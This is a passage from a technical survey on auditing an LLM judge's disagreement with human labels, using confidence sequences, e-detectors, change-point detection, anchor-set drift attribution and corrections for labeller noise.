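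Eventually the intervals no longer overlap, and their running intersection is empty. Howard and colleagues regard this as a likely sign that the rate has drifted. In the example, the intersection would become empty about 1,400 labels, or 70 days, after the change. One commercial system for online experiments responds to an empty intersection by discarding all earlier data and starting again. Howard and colleagues object that the display then goes overnight from great precision to almost no information, and may have misled people just before the reset. They recommend using the latest interval instead of the running intersection whenever the rate may change. In that case, the normal-mixture and empirical-Bernstein intervals cover the average rate so far.

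### Asymptotic confidence sequences

An ordinary confidence interval based on the normal approximation is only approximately valid, and the approximation improves as the sample grows. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) developed the equivalent confidence sequences for repeated looks at the data in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*. For a stable rate, their main formula is the normal-mixture margin with the observed standard deviation in place of 0.5. At 8% disagreement and ρ = 0.1, this gives margins of about 9.9, 2.6 and 0.9 percentage points at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels.

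This is the same substitution that failed in Howard and colleagues' simulation. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that, as labels accumulate, the ratio of the resulting margin to that of some exact confidence sequence approaches 1. They do not claim that the substitution keeps the error below 5% at any particular sample size. The exact sequence is usually unknown, and the theorem doesn't specify how many labels are needed for a good approximation.

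Until the first disagreement, the observed standard deviation is zero, so the interval is the single point 0% and any judge would pass after one agreement. The auditor therefore has to ignore the interval until a minimum number of labels has been collected. Even 100 labels may be too few for a very good judge. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance of no disagreement in the first 100 labels, and the interval would then exclude the true rate.

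One variant starts the sequence at m labels and has a margin after n labels of σ̂ × √[(a² + ln(n/m))/n], where σ̂ is the observed standard deviation and a is about 2.80 for a 95% sequence. With m = 100, the margin is 7.6 percentage points at 100 labels and 2.7 at 1,000.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, narrow the interval further by also fixing a maximum number of labels. Their intervals are approximately valid at every look between m labels and a chosen multiple of m. If an audit first checks the interval at 100 labels and ends by 1,000, a constant margin of about 2.8 standard errors is enough, which is 2.4 percentage points at 1,000 labels. The guarantee no longer holds if the audit continues past 1,000. This method is a continuous version of Pocock's plan.

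These methods are most useful where no exact sequence exists, for example when estimating the effect of a medical treatment from non-randomised records. Disagreement on yes-or-no labels has an exact sequence, which is only about half a percentage point wider at 1,000 labels. The extra width seems worth accepting for a reassurance decision, which an operator will often want to make on a few hundred labels.

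### Kappa

Cohen's kappa is not an average over items, so the auditor can't apply these formulas to it directly. It is, however, a function of three proportions. Let d be the disagreement rate, j the share of items the judge rejects and h the share people reject. Then

κ = 1 − d / [ j(1 − h) + h(1 − j) ],

where the denominator is the rate of disagreement expected by chance. The auditor can run a confidence sequence for each unknown proportion and report the lowest and highest kappa that the intervals allow.

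All the intervals must be right at once, so the auditor divides the error allowance among the sequences, as in a Bonferroni correction. With a 5% allowance, two sequences get 2.5% each. *CELEUS* divides its allowance this way between the error from evaluating only part of a question pool and the error from treating the pool as representative of all questions.

In the running example, the judge's rejection rate j needs no confidence sequence, because the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 daily items are on record. Suppose the judge rejects a steady 20% of items. After 1,000 labels, people have rejected 200 items and disagreed with the judge on 80, so the estimated kappa is 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. If each sequence is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the even-mixture intervals are 5.1% to 11.7% for d and 15.5% to 25.1% for h. Combining the highest d with the lowest h gives the lowest kappa, 0.60,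 and the opposite combination gives the highest, 0.85.

Dividing the allowance adds little to that width. With the normal mixture at 1,000 labels, the margins are 8% wider for two sequences than for one, and about 25% wider for ten. Assuming the worst combination of d and h adds more. If h were known to be 20%, the interval for kappa would be 0.64 to 0.84.

Kappa becomes very hard to audit when one verdict dominates. Suppose the judge and the human labelers each reject 5% of items (j = h = 5%) and disagree on 8%, so kappa is 0.16. After 1,000 labels, the interval for h is 2.7% to 8.2%. Even with impossible combinations excluded, such as a disagreement rate above j + h, kappa could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.59. The same labels determine the disagreement rate to within about three percentage points. An operator who needs a decision in weeks should therefore set the limit on disagreement and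 treat kappa as secondary.

### Error within one verdict class

An overall disagreement rate of 8% can hide very different error rates among approvals and rejections. To estimate these rates separately, the auditor runs one confidence sequence on the labelled items that the judge approved and another on those it rejected. Because the operator draws items at random, the labelled approvals are a random sample of all approvals, and the same holds for rejections.

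Suppose the 80 disagreements in the first kappa example consist of 40 wrong approvals and 40 wrong rejections. With 2.5% error for each sequence, the intervals after 1,000 labels are:

| Judge's verdict | Labels | Disagreements | Observed rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 40 | 5% | 2.5% to 8.6% |
| Rejected | 200 | 40 | 20% | 11.3% to 31.2% |

The rate of wrong approvals is well below 15%, so an operator worried mainly about those already has a useful answer. The rate of wrong rejections is above 8%, but it could be higher or lower than 15%.

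The auditor can also condition on the human verdict, for example to find how often the judge approves items that a person would reject. The method is the same, but the auditor doesn't know which items a person would reject until people have labelled them.

Small classes are slow to audit because a class's confidence sequence updates only when an item in that class is labelled. On average, four of the 20 labels collected each day go to the judge's rejections. Narrowing their interval to about five points either side of 20% would take roughly 900 labelled rejections, or 225 days.

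## How is a decline detected after a long good record?

The alarm test in the running example assumes one disagreement rate for the whole audit. If a judge does well for months and then declines, the test therefore counts the good months as evidence against raising an alarm.

### How past agreement delays the alarm

On average, each label changes the logarithm of the alarm wealth by −0.0225 when the rate is 8% and by +0.0270 when it is 15%. After 1,000 labels (50 days) at 8%, the log wealth is about −22.5, so the wealth is less than a billionth of a dollar. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches $20, whose logarithm is 3.0. If the rate then jumps to 15%, the log wealth has to rise by 25.5, which takes about 25.5/0.0270 = 944 labels, or 47 days. A test that started on the day of the change would take 111 labels, or six days.

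Each further good label delays detection of a decline by about 0.83 labels. After 10,000 good labels, the test would need about 8,400 more labels to detect one, which is over a year of labelling. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the test is by then nearly useless as an alarm.

Confidence sequences for the average rate so far react slowly for the same reason. With the normal mixture (ρ = 0.1), the lower end of the interval rises above 8% about 980 labels after the jump. If the judge had been at 15% from the start, it would have done so after 480 labels.

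### Comparing the running error with a baseline

The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas allows the error rate to move. It tracks the running error, which is the average of the disagreement probabilities of all items labelled so far, even if every item has a different one. The test has three steps:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper confidence limit for the error rate from a labelled holdout set, using half of the error allowance.
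2. After deployment, update a lower confidence sequence for the running error with each label, using the other half.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so its probability over the whole audit is at most the full allowance.

For the same observed disagreement rate, a larger holdout set gives a lower alarm threshold. If a judge disagrees with people on 10 of 200 test items, the estimated rate is 5% but the upper limit is 9%, so a tolerance of three points puts the threshold at 12%. With 50 disagreements in 1,000 items, the upper limit is about 6.5% and the threshold 9.5%. An operator who already knows the highest acceptable rate can use it as a fixed threshold and skip the first step, as Podkopaev and Ramdas also suggest.

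The test uses only the errors, so new topics, longer answers or a different mix of users don't affect it unless they raise the disagreement rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones and tested for a ten-point rise in its error. Some distortions did little harm. Only a shift in the digit's position consistently set off the alarm, though it looks like the mildest distortion to a human eye.

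They also simulated a rival betting method that tests whether the data distribution stays the same. Its evidence looked much the same under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. When a harmful shift had happened before monitoring began, its evidence did not grow because there was no change to detect.

### Which bounds survive a moving rate

The test requires a lower bound that is valid for the running error, which adaptive betting doesn't provide. Suppose the error rate is 4% for the first 500 labels and 12% for the next 500, so the running error never exceeds 8%. A gambler who learns from past labels may bet almost nothing in the first half and λ = 0.951 in the second. The expected factor per label in the second half is 1 + 0.951 × 0.04 = 1.038, so wealth tends to grow even though the null hypothesis is true.

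Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore restrict betting-based bounds to data with a common mean. For a changing mean, they use an empirical-Bernstein bound that averages over many values of λ. Each value stays fixed for the whole stream, so every label has equal weight and a low early rate offsets a high later one. In a simulation where they made the data harder after every 200 observations, the empirical-Bernstein bound was the only valid one among those they compared, and the test based on it consistently detected the harmful rise.

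The running error can still be the wrong quantity to monitor, because it describes the whole record, whereas an operator deciding whether to rely on tomorrow's verdicts needs the current rate. If a judge disagrees with human labels on 5% of items for 1,000 labels and then on 15%, its running error stays below the 8% limit for another 428 labels. Even an auditor who knew the running error exactly would have to wait three weeks for it to cross that limit.

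### Starting a new bet before every label

The auditor doesn't know when a decline will begin, but can start a new test before every label and raise an alarm when any of the tests detects a decline. One of these tests will start when the decline does, so the earlier good record won't offset its evidence. Two classical procedures do this by updating a single number after each label.

Let L be the factor by which a label multiplies a bet, 1.875 for a disagreement and 0.924 for an agreement. The CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page published in 1954, follows the most successful of the bets started so far:

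Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1).

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, adds all the bets together:

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

Both start at M₀ = 0. In CUSUM, a bet that has fallen below one dollar gives way to a fresh dollar. In Shiryaev–Roberts, the gambler adds a fresh dollar before every label and leaves the old money in play. Here are both procedures on the six labels that earlier illustrated the alarm wealth:

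| Label | Verdicts | Single bet | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | agree | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.78 |
| 3 | disagree | 1.60 | 1.88 | 5.21 |
| 4 | agree | 1.48 | 1.73 | 5.74 |
| 5 | disagree | 2.77 | 3.25 | 12.63 |
| 6 | agree | 2.56 | 3.00 | 12.59 |

A threshold of 20 would be far too low for either procedure. With so many bets, one will eventually succeed by luck and cause a false alarm. The usual guarantee therefore concerns the average run length, which is the expected number of labels before a false alarm when nothing has changed.

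### Why the threshold guarantees the run length

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, extend both procedures from likelihood ratios to any e-process. They define an e-detector as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value at any stopping time τ is at most the expected value of τ when no change has occurred. For an e-process, the expected value at any stopping time is at most 1.

The Shiryaev–Roberts sum is an e-detector because each dollar bet makes no profit on average while the judge is acceptable. The gambler has put in τ dollars by label τ, so the expected total is at most the expected number of labels. CUSUM never exceeds this sum, so it is also an e-detector.

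The guarantee follows in one line. If the auditor raises the alarm when M first reaches 1/α, then M is at least 1/α at the alarm, and so

average run length = E[τ] ≥ E[M at the alarm] ≥ 1/α.

A threshold of 10,000 thus guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 labels, or 500 days in the running example. As with a single bet, the labels need not be independent, and the rate may vary as long as it stays below 8%.

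After a jump to 15%, the dollar staked at the moment of the change needs an average of about ln(10,000)/0.0270 = 341 labels, or 17 days, to reach 10,000. Overshoot raises that average to at most 364. The figure doesn't depend on how long the judge did well beforehand. It overstates the delay for Shiryaev–Roberts, because the dollars staked at nearby times grow too. An approximate calculation puts the average delay for that method closer to 200 labels.

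CUSUM needs about 341 labels at this threshold because it doesn't add the bets together, but its false alarms are much rarer than guaranteed. At a constant 8%, its average run length is more than half a million labels. A threshold of roughly 180 would be enough for an average run length of 10,000 labels and would cut the average delay to about 165.

The auditor has to find that lower threshold by calculation or simulation. For yes-or-no labels, the auditor can simulate the worst case, a judge at exactly 8%, since a lower rate only makes alarms rarer. Graded verdicts have no such obvious worst case. Shin and colleagues consider 1/α the only reasonable threshold when the distribution before the change is unknown and may vary. In that case they recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, which never raises the alarm later than CUSUM at the same threshold.

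The detector was tested on real data, the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point differences from 2010 to 2018. It looked for a rise in the average difference from −1 or lower to above +1, assuming only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. It was set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, before a false alarm. It raised the alarm in the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

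### When the new rate is unknown

A detector tuned to a rate of 15% can miss a smaller decline. If the rate is 10%, the logarithm of each bet on 15% falls by about 0.008 per label on average, so the bets tend to shrink and the statistic crosses the threshold only through an unusual run of labels. The mixture method also works here, because an average of e-detectors is an e-detector.

Suppose the auditor splits each dollar equally among bets on 12%, 15% and 30%. After a jump to 15%, the delay rises from about 341 labels to at most 381, because the 15% bet alone must now reach 30,000. After a jump to 30%, the delay falls from 69 labels to about 50. Shin and colleagues also give a version that adds bets as the record grows, for auditors who can't name a plausible range. Reporting only the best-performing bet is generally not valid, as with e-values.

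### How short can the delay be?

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a limit for every possible detector. Let γ be the average run length and I the information per label, meaning the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the closest acceptable one. For a change from 8% to 15%, I is 0.0270, the same as the average growth of the log wealth. As γ becomes large, the average delay for the least favourable moment of change is at least about

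ln(γ)/I.

The proof divides the record into blocks of f labels, each slightly shorter than this. If the average run length is γ, some block must have a false-alarm probability of at most f/γ, given no earlier alarm. If the judge declines at the start of that block, the new rate can make an alarm in the block more probable, but hardly ever by a factor larger than the likelihood ratio that f labels build up. The block is too short for that ratio to reach γ, so the probability of an alarm before the block ends tends to zero as γ grows.

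Ram and Ramdas also construct a detector that achieves this limit for values between 0 and 1, so it covers graded verdicts. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that a calibrated CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay when the distributions before and after the change are both known.

With γ = 10,000 the formula gives a delay of 341 labels, but the calibrated CUSUM averages about 165. They differ because the theorem describes very large γ and ignores terms that still matter at 10,000. The formula is more useful for showing how the delay depends on the false alarm rate and the size of the change. In the limit, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 85 labels, or four days, to the delay. Halving the change in percentage points roughly quadruples the delay, because I shrinks with the square of the change.

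### Run length or lifetime error?

An average run length of 10,000 labels is a weaker guarantee than a 5% probability of ever raising a false alarm, because an average can be high even when early false alarms are likely. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at the first label with probability one half, and otherwise waits until label 20,000, has an average run length of about 10,000.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors rule out such behaviour. While nothing has changed, the probability of an alarm within the first t labels is at most t divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, that probability is at most 5% over 500 labels and 73% over a year of 7,300. The limit also holds when the end of monitoring depends on the data. If an operator replaces the judge after 2,000 labels on average, the probability of a false alarm before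 then is at most 20%.

This stronger property keeps short delays meaningful. Ramdas's *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives an example in which no bet could reliably gain evidence of the change, yet a detector has an average run length within two observations of its target and a worst-case delay of at most two.

An operator who wants to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm can still restart the bets. Shin and colleagues note that this works if the starting stakes are reduced to add up to at most one dollar and the threshold stays at 20. Later bets must then start with very small stakes, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

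Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give one construction that can provide either guarantee, depending on the stakes chosen. For the stricter guarantee, they suggest making the stake for the bet started at label s proportional to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²). In the running example, this gives a stake of 59 cents at the first label and about a thousandth of a cent at label 1,001.

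The next table gives approximate delays after a jump from 8% to 15%, counting only the bet started at the change and ignoring overshoot:

| Good labels before the change | Single bet, threshold 20 | Restarted bets with shrinking stakes, threshold 20 | Restarted bets of one dollar, threshold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 130 | 341 |
| 1,000 | 944 | 539 | 341 |
| 10,000 | 8,443 | 643 | 341 |
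| Guarantee | at most 5% chance of ever a false alarm | at most 5% chance of ever a false alarm | average run length of at least 10,000 |

The single bet is slightly faster at detecting a judge that is bad from the start, so it suits an acceptance audit. It is hard to justify for long monitoring because shrinking stakes give the same guarantee with a far shorter delay. One-dollar stakes are better still if the operator can tolerate an occasional needless investigation. If an alarm would trigger something expensive or hard to reverse, the stricter guarantee may be worth the extra 10 to 15 days of delay.

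Saha and Ramdas designed their method for a different case, where nobody has specified an acceptable range in advance. It compares the record with every constant distribution that could have produced it, so it can detect a change from any unknown rate to any other. When applied to a judge, it can therefore also flag an improvement or a harmless rise from 3% to 6%.

Under the stricter guarantee, Saha and Ramdas's method has an infinite average delay. A steady 15% counts as "no change" in their setting, so the detector must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm on such a record. It therefore has some chance of never raising an alarm after a real change to 15%. Saha and Ramdas instead prove that the delay is short with high probability.

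### A decline in one kind of item

Restarting the bets removes the effect of old labels, but pooling different kinds of work can still dilute a decline in one of them. Suppose disagreement rises from 8% to 50% on 5% of the items, such as answers in one language, and stays at 8% elsewhere. The pooled rate becomes 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 50% = 10.1%. A pooled bet on 15% tends to shrink when the actual rate is 10.1%.

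Of the 20 daily labels, one on average comes from the failing type. With a threshold of 10,000, the approximate delays are:

| Monitor | Rate the bet assumes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All items together | 15% | no reliable detection |
| All items together | 10.1% | 3,300 labels, or 165 days |
| The failing type alone | 15% | 34 labels of that type, or 34 days |
| The failing type alone | 50% | 15 labels of that type, or 15 days |

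Monitoring the type separately detects the decline roughly 5 to 11 times as fast here, even though it uses only one label in twenty. The auditor must fix the types in advance and assign each item to one before seeing the human label. Each type also needs its own acceptable disagreement rate. If people and the judge normally disagree on 14% of legal questions, a limit of 8% for that type would set off an alarm even though nothing had changed.

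How the auditor divides the error allowance among types depends on the guarantee. For a run-length guarantee, each type can have its own Shiryaev–Roberts sum, updated only when a label of that type arrives. Each label then adds one new dollar to one of the sums, so the total across all types is on average at most the number of labels, as with a single sum. The auditor can therefore raise the alarm when any type's sum reaches 10,000 and still have an average run length of at least 10,000 labels overall, however many types there are. This applies what Ramdas calls an exposure clock, which counts labels collected rather than time elapsed. A type with 5% of the labels automatically uses about 5% of the false-alarm allowance.

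To limit the lifetime false-alarm probability, the auditor has to divide the 5% explicitly among the types. With 20 types and equal shares, each gets 0.25% and the threshold rises from 20 to 400. For the bet on 50%, reaching the higher threshold takes only about five more labels of the failing type. An operator mainly worried about one dangerous type could instead give it 2.5% and divide the rest among the other nineteen.

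Separate monitors are slow to detect a broad decline. If every type goes from 8% to 15%, each type's bet needs about 341 labels of that type, which takes nearly a year at one per day. The auditor can cover both broad and narrow declines by averaging a pooled e-detector with the sum of the separate e-detectors. The pooled bet must then reach 20,000, so detecting a broad decline takes about 26 more labels. Detecting a narrow decline with the separate bet on 50% takes only one or two more.

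Once several types have set off alarms, the operator will want to know how many of the alarms are false. According to *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025), a run-length guarantee for each stream separately doesn't answer this. One common measure is the false discovery rate, the expected share of detections that are false. According to the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), this rate is more useful in large systems than the number of false alarms per period. The procedures in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) control the rate under suitable conditions, and they had shorter delays than existing methods in the paper's numerical experiments.

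However, controlling the false discovery rate conflicts with having a finite average run length. Even if no type has changed, a detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm. That alarm is false, so an operator who waits for the first alarm will have a false discovery rate of 100%. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* therefore proposes "error over patience" measures, which judge errors relative to how long monitoring has lasted. They don't require the streams to be independent.

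The separate Shiryaev–Roberts sums guarantee that, if no type has changed, the expected number of types with a false alarm after n labels is at most n/10,000. For a quarter with 1,800 labels, that limit is 0.18, so two alarms would be good evidence that at least one type has declined. They would not show whether the judge, the work or the human standard had changed.

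## Did the judge change, or did the work or the human standard change?

Suppose disagreement in the running example was 8% for months and has now risen to 15%. The provider may have updated the judge, the incoming items may have become harder, or the people who label them may have become stricter. The operator needs to know which, because retraining might fix a judge that has become worse, but if the labellers have drifted, it would fit the judge to a standard nobody chose.

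### Why the live labels can't show the cause

Whether a person disagrees with the judge on a new item depends on the judge, the person and the item, and a change in any of them can raise the rate from 8% to 15%:

- The judge starts approving items that it used to reject correctly, and these make up 7% of the work.
- Hard items, with a disagreement rate of 25%, grow from 15% to 50% of the work. The rate on the other items stays at 5%.
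- People start rejecting items that they and the judge both used to approve, again 7% of the work.

In all three cases, the record is a random series of zeros and ones with 15% ones, so no calculation on that series can distinguish the cases, however many labels are collected.

The operator can get hints from other records. In the second case, the disagreement rate within each type of item doesn't change, though the operator's categories may not capture what makes the new items hard. The judge's rejection rate, which the operator knows from all 10,000 daily verdicts, falls by seven points in the first case and stays the same in the third, but easier work would also lower it.

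The term "judge drift" is ambiguous. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define it as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy when the stream of cases changes. Li uses it for a change in the judge itself.

### Rescoring a fixed set of items

Li's *Who Drifted*, a preprint from June 2026, distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the work by holding the items and their human labels fixed. In Li's setting, a cheap model scores all of a product's output and a stronger judge scores a sample. An alarm goes off when quality appears to fall, which may mean that the product got worse or that the stronger judge became harsher.

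Li adds an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores repeatedly. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, compute the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors. Do this separately for each rubric, such as correctness, and rescale the gaps to run from 0 to 1. These averages are the baselines.
2. At regular intervals, draw an anchor at random, have the current judge score it, and compute the new gap g.
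3. Bet that the gap has moved. For each rubric, one bet multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(baseline − g) and another by 1 + λ(g − baseline). With R rubrics, the anchor alarm goes off when any of the 2R bets reaches 2R/α.
4. Run a second e-process on the live scores to detect a fall in quality.
5. If the live alarm goes off, wait for W more items, the guard window. Blame the product if the anchor alarm stays silent until the window ends. Blame the judge if the anchor alarm goes off first or within the window.

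The proof uses the fact that an anchor's gap depends only on the item, its stored human label and the current judge. Harder questions or a worse product change neither the stored items nor their labels. So if the judge hasn't changed, the average gap stays at the baseline, every bet is fair, and the probability of ever wrongly blaming the judge is at most α. A longer guard window doesn't weaken this bound, because it covers every anchor alarm, however late.

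There is no such limit on wrongly blaming the product. A judge that becomes harsher also lowers the live scores, and may set off the live alarm more than W items before the anchor alarm. The auditor can make this less likely by using more anchors, rescoring them more often or waiting longer.

### How well the attribution worked

Li tested the method on two public datasets of 1,498 items each. HelpSteer2 contains assistant answers that people rated on five rubrics, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change at item 300, and Li ran every condition with 60 random seeds. In the main configuration, the strong judge scored 30% of the live items and rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. The allowance was 10% for each kind of false alarm.

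Li tested a real version change by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which moved the average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly upwards. The anchor alarm detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, after a median of 498 and 555 items respectively. In Li's runs, the method never attributed the change to the product, but Li concedes that this was partly due to the design, because the live monitor checked only for falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them.

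A stricter prompt was the harder test. Li told the same model to choose the lower score when in doubt, which lowered most averages, by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. In half of the 120 runs per dataset, the product also got worse. The table shows how often the method blamed only the product:

| Guard window, in items | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
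| 300 | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The larger shift on TL;DR made attribution easier, because the anchor alarm went off after a median of 205 items instead of 370. When both had changed, Li counted "judge" as the right answer, so an operator who gets that answer still has to check the product after repairing the judge.

With fewer anchors and less frequent rescoring, the method usually attributed a change in the judge to the product. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a guard window of 50. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every fifth item, the method attributed the drop to the product in none of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 6 of 120 on TL;DR. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every twentieth item, it did so in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. The live alarm still went off, so the operator would have known that something was wrong but looked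 for the cause in the product. With the smaller anchor set, the method also missed the version change in 56 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Li compared the anchor e-process with two older detectors on the same rescored anchors. A rolling z-test, which compares recent gaps with the baseline after every observation and makes no correction for repeated looks, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of TL;DR streams. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, did much better on false alarms after Li calibrated it on 60 unchanged streams, with 8% and 3%. But it detected the version change in only 8% and 40% of runs, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process, which had 3% false alarms on both datasets. (The 97% probably reflects two of the 60 HelpSteer2 alarms having come before the change.)

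The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge read every item, and the anchors accounted for 20 of those percentage points. Anchors are attractive in the running example because they require no new human labels, and rescoring 200 of them every day would add only 2% to the judge's work. A live alarm based on 20 human labels a day takes days to go off, so the anchors would usually show whether the judge had changed before the alarm went off.

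Li's gap is signed, so the average gap can stay the same when a judge starts making equally many errors in both directions. An auditor who wants to detect disagreement should instead track the share of anchors on which the judge and the human label differ.

### What anchors can miss

Li injected every change into stored scores at a known moment, and all the judges were Gemini models. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about gradual changes or judges from other providers.

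The proof also assumes that the judge's score for a given item is fixed, but a real judge's score can vary between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave unchanged judges identical inputs and found that pairwise verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average. If two runs on the same item differ that often, a baseline from a single pass over 200 anchors has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the auditor kept rescoring the anchors indefinitely, the test would eventually detect that error and falsely indicate that the judge had changed. Averaging ten passes for the baseline reduces the error to 0.6 points, and the auditor can also bet only on changes larger than some tolerance.

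Only a change in the judge can change its scores on the anchors, but not every change in the judge will. Li pools the anchors across topics, so an update that harms only one topic is harder to detect. The anchors can also miss an update that harms only kinds of work that didn't exist when the auditor chose them. Adding recent items helps, but the auditor should keep running the old anchors alongside them for a while, because if the judge changed just before the new baseline, that baseline already includes the damage.

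Anchors also lose their value if they enter the judge's training data, because the judge may then match the stored labels while doing worse on everything else. HelpSteer2 and TL;DR are public, so a later model may well have trained on them. An operator can cause the same problem by reusing labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix adds about 300 newly labelled items a week to its judge's tuning data, which means those items can't also serve as anchors.

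### How labelling errors distort the measured rate

So far the human label has been the reference, but people make mistakes. Let d be the judge's true disagreement rate with the intended standard, and e the probability that a label is wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts, if the two kinds of error are independent, the measured rate is

m = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e.

The first term is the rate of judge errors where the label is correct, and the second is the rate of correct verdicts where the label is wrong. With d = 8% and e = 5%, m is 7.6% + 4.6% = 12.2%.

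The errors may not be independent. A fluent but false answer can mislead both the judge and a hurried labeller, and their matching mistakes then count as agreement. The table shows how far labelling errors of 5% can move the measured rate:

| True disagreement rate | Measured, independent errors | Measured, all label errors match judge errors | Measured, no label errors match judge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
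| 8% | 12.2% | 3% | 13% |
| 15% | 18.5% | 10% | 20% |

With independent errors, the alarm bet on a 15% rate goes off for this acceptable judge after about 415 labels on average, or three weeks. It is also harder for the judge to pass, because the usual reassurance bet tends to shrink when the measured rate is 12.2%. Even a bet tuned to that rate needs about 920 labels, compared with 133 when the labels are correct.

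Errors that the judge and the human labelers share are more dangerous. If they make a judge at the 15% limit measure at 10%, it passes the reassurance bet after about 360 labels on average. The sequential guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it only limits wrong conclusions about how often the judge disagrees with the labels people gave, whether or not those labels are correct.

### Disagreement between labellers

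Even a perfect judge would disagree with the labels on 5% of items in this example, so noisy labels limit the agreement an audit can show. The auditor can estimate the noise by having two people label the same items. If each errs independently on 5% of items, they disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. *EUDAIMONIA*'s annotators disagreed with one another on 11.1%, which would imply an error rate of about 5.9% per person. On the same assumptions, its judge's measured disagreement of 13.3% corresponds to a true error rate of about 8.4%.

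The correction, d = (m − e)/(1 − 2e), is sensitive to e. For a measured rate m of 12.2%, the corrected rate d is 8% if e is 5%, but 9.8% if e is 3% and 6.0% if e is 7%. An operator who sets a limit on d therefore has to allow for the uncertainty in both m and e. Two labellers who share a misconception will also agree with each other, which makes e look smaller than it is.

A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 model responses on a five-point scale and gave the same score to only 56%. The judge matched one of them on 80% and the other on 62%. Nearly all the differences were a single point, so counting only larger differences as disagreements would remove most of this noise.

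How much people disagree depends heavily on the task. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about 25% of items. By contrast, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 among nine annotators, and argues that labeller noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of its judges' disagreement with people.

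The five-label study also found that its judge did much better on items where people agreed. So if incoming work gets harder, people should disagree more with each other as the judge disagrees more with them. Netflix's weekly check uses this relation. At least three people rate each item, and their majority verdict is the reference. The judge passes if its score against that reference is no more than two standard deviations below the average individual rater's. When a week's items are difficult, the raters agree less and the passing range widens. During a five-week test, the judge stayed within that range on every measure.

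Careless raters widen the band too, so a decline in the quality of the human labels could hide a decline in the judge. With only three raters, the standard deviation is a very rough estimate. If all the raters become stricter together, the band may stay narrow while the unchanged judge falls outside it.

### Settling disagreements

Adjudication reduces random labelling errors. Suppose two people label each item and a third decides when they differ. If each person independently mislabels 5% of items, the final label is wrong on only 0.7% of items, and the judge's true error rate of 8% is measured as 8.6%. Each item takes about 2.1 labels, so the daily budget of 20 labels covers nine or ten items instead of 20.

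The operator might save labour by adjudicating only the items where the first label contradicts the judge. This would correct labels that wrongly contradict the judge but not those that wrongly support it. A judge with an error rate of exactly 15% would then measure at 14.25% and eventually pass.

The adjudicators shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because people who start from it may accept it too readily, especially on a subjective quality such as fluency. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two annotators saw the judge's prediction on each of several qualities and marked whether they agreed. They differed on at least one quality in 47 of 100 samples and settled these cases by discussion. The judge's verdicts matched their consensus 99% of the time on sentiment but only 73% of the time on fluency.

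*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports very different results under two labeling procedures. One study used reconciled labels, while in a later one, eight annotators worked without seeing the judge's output. The agreement of these blinded annotators was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.135 on 30 pairs of texts. The difference between the studies may partly reflect different instructions or interpretations of the task, so it doesn't measure the effect of blinding alone.

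### When people become stricter

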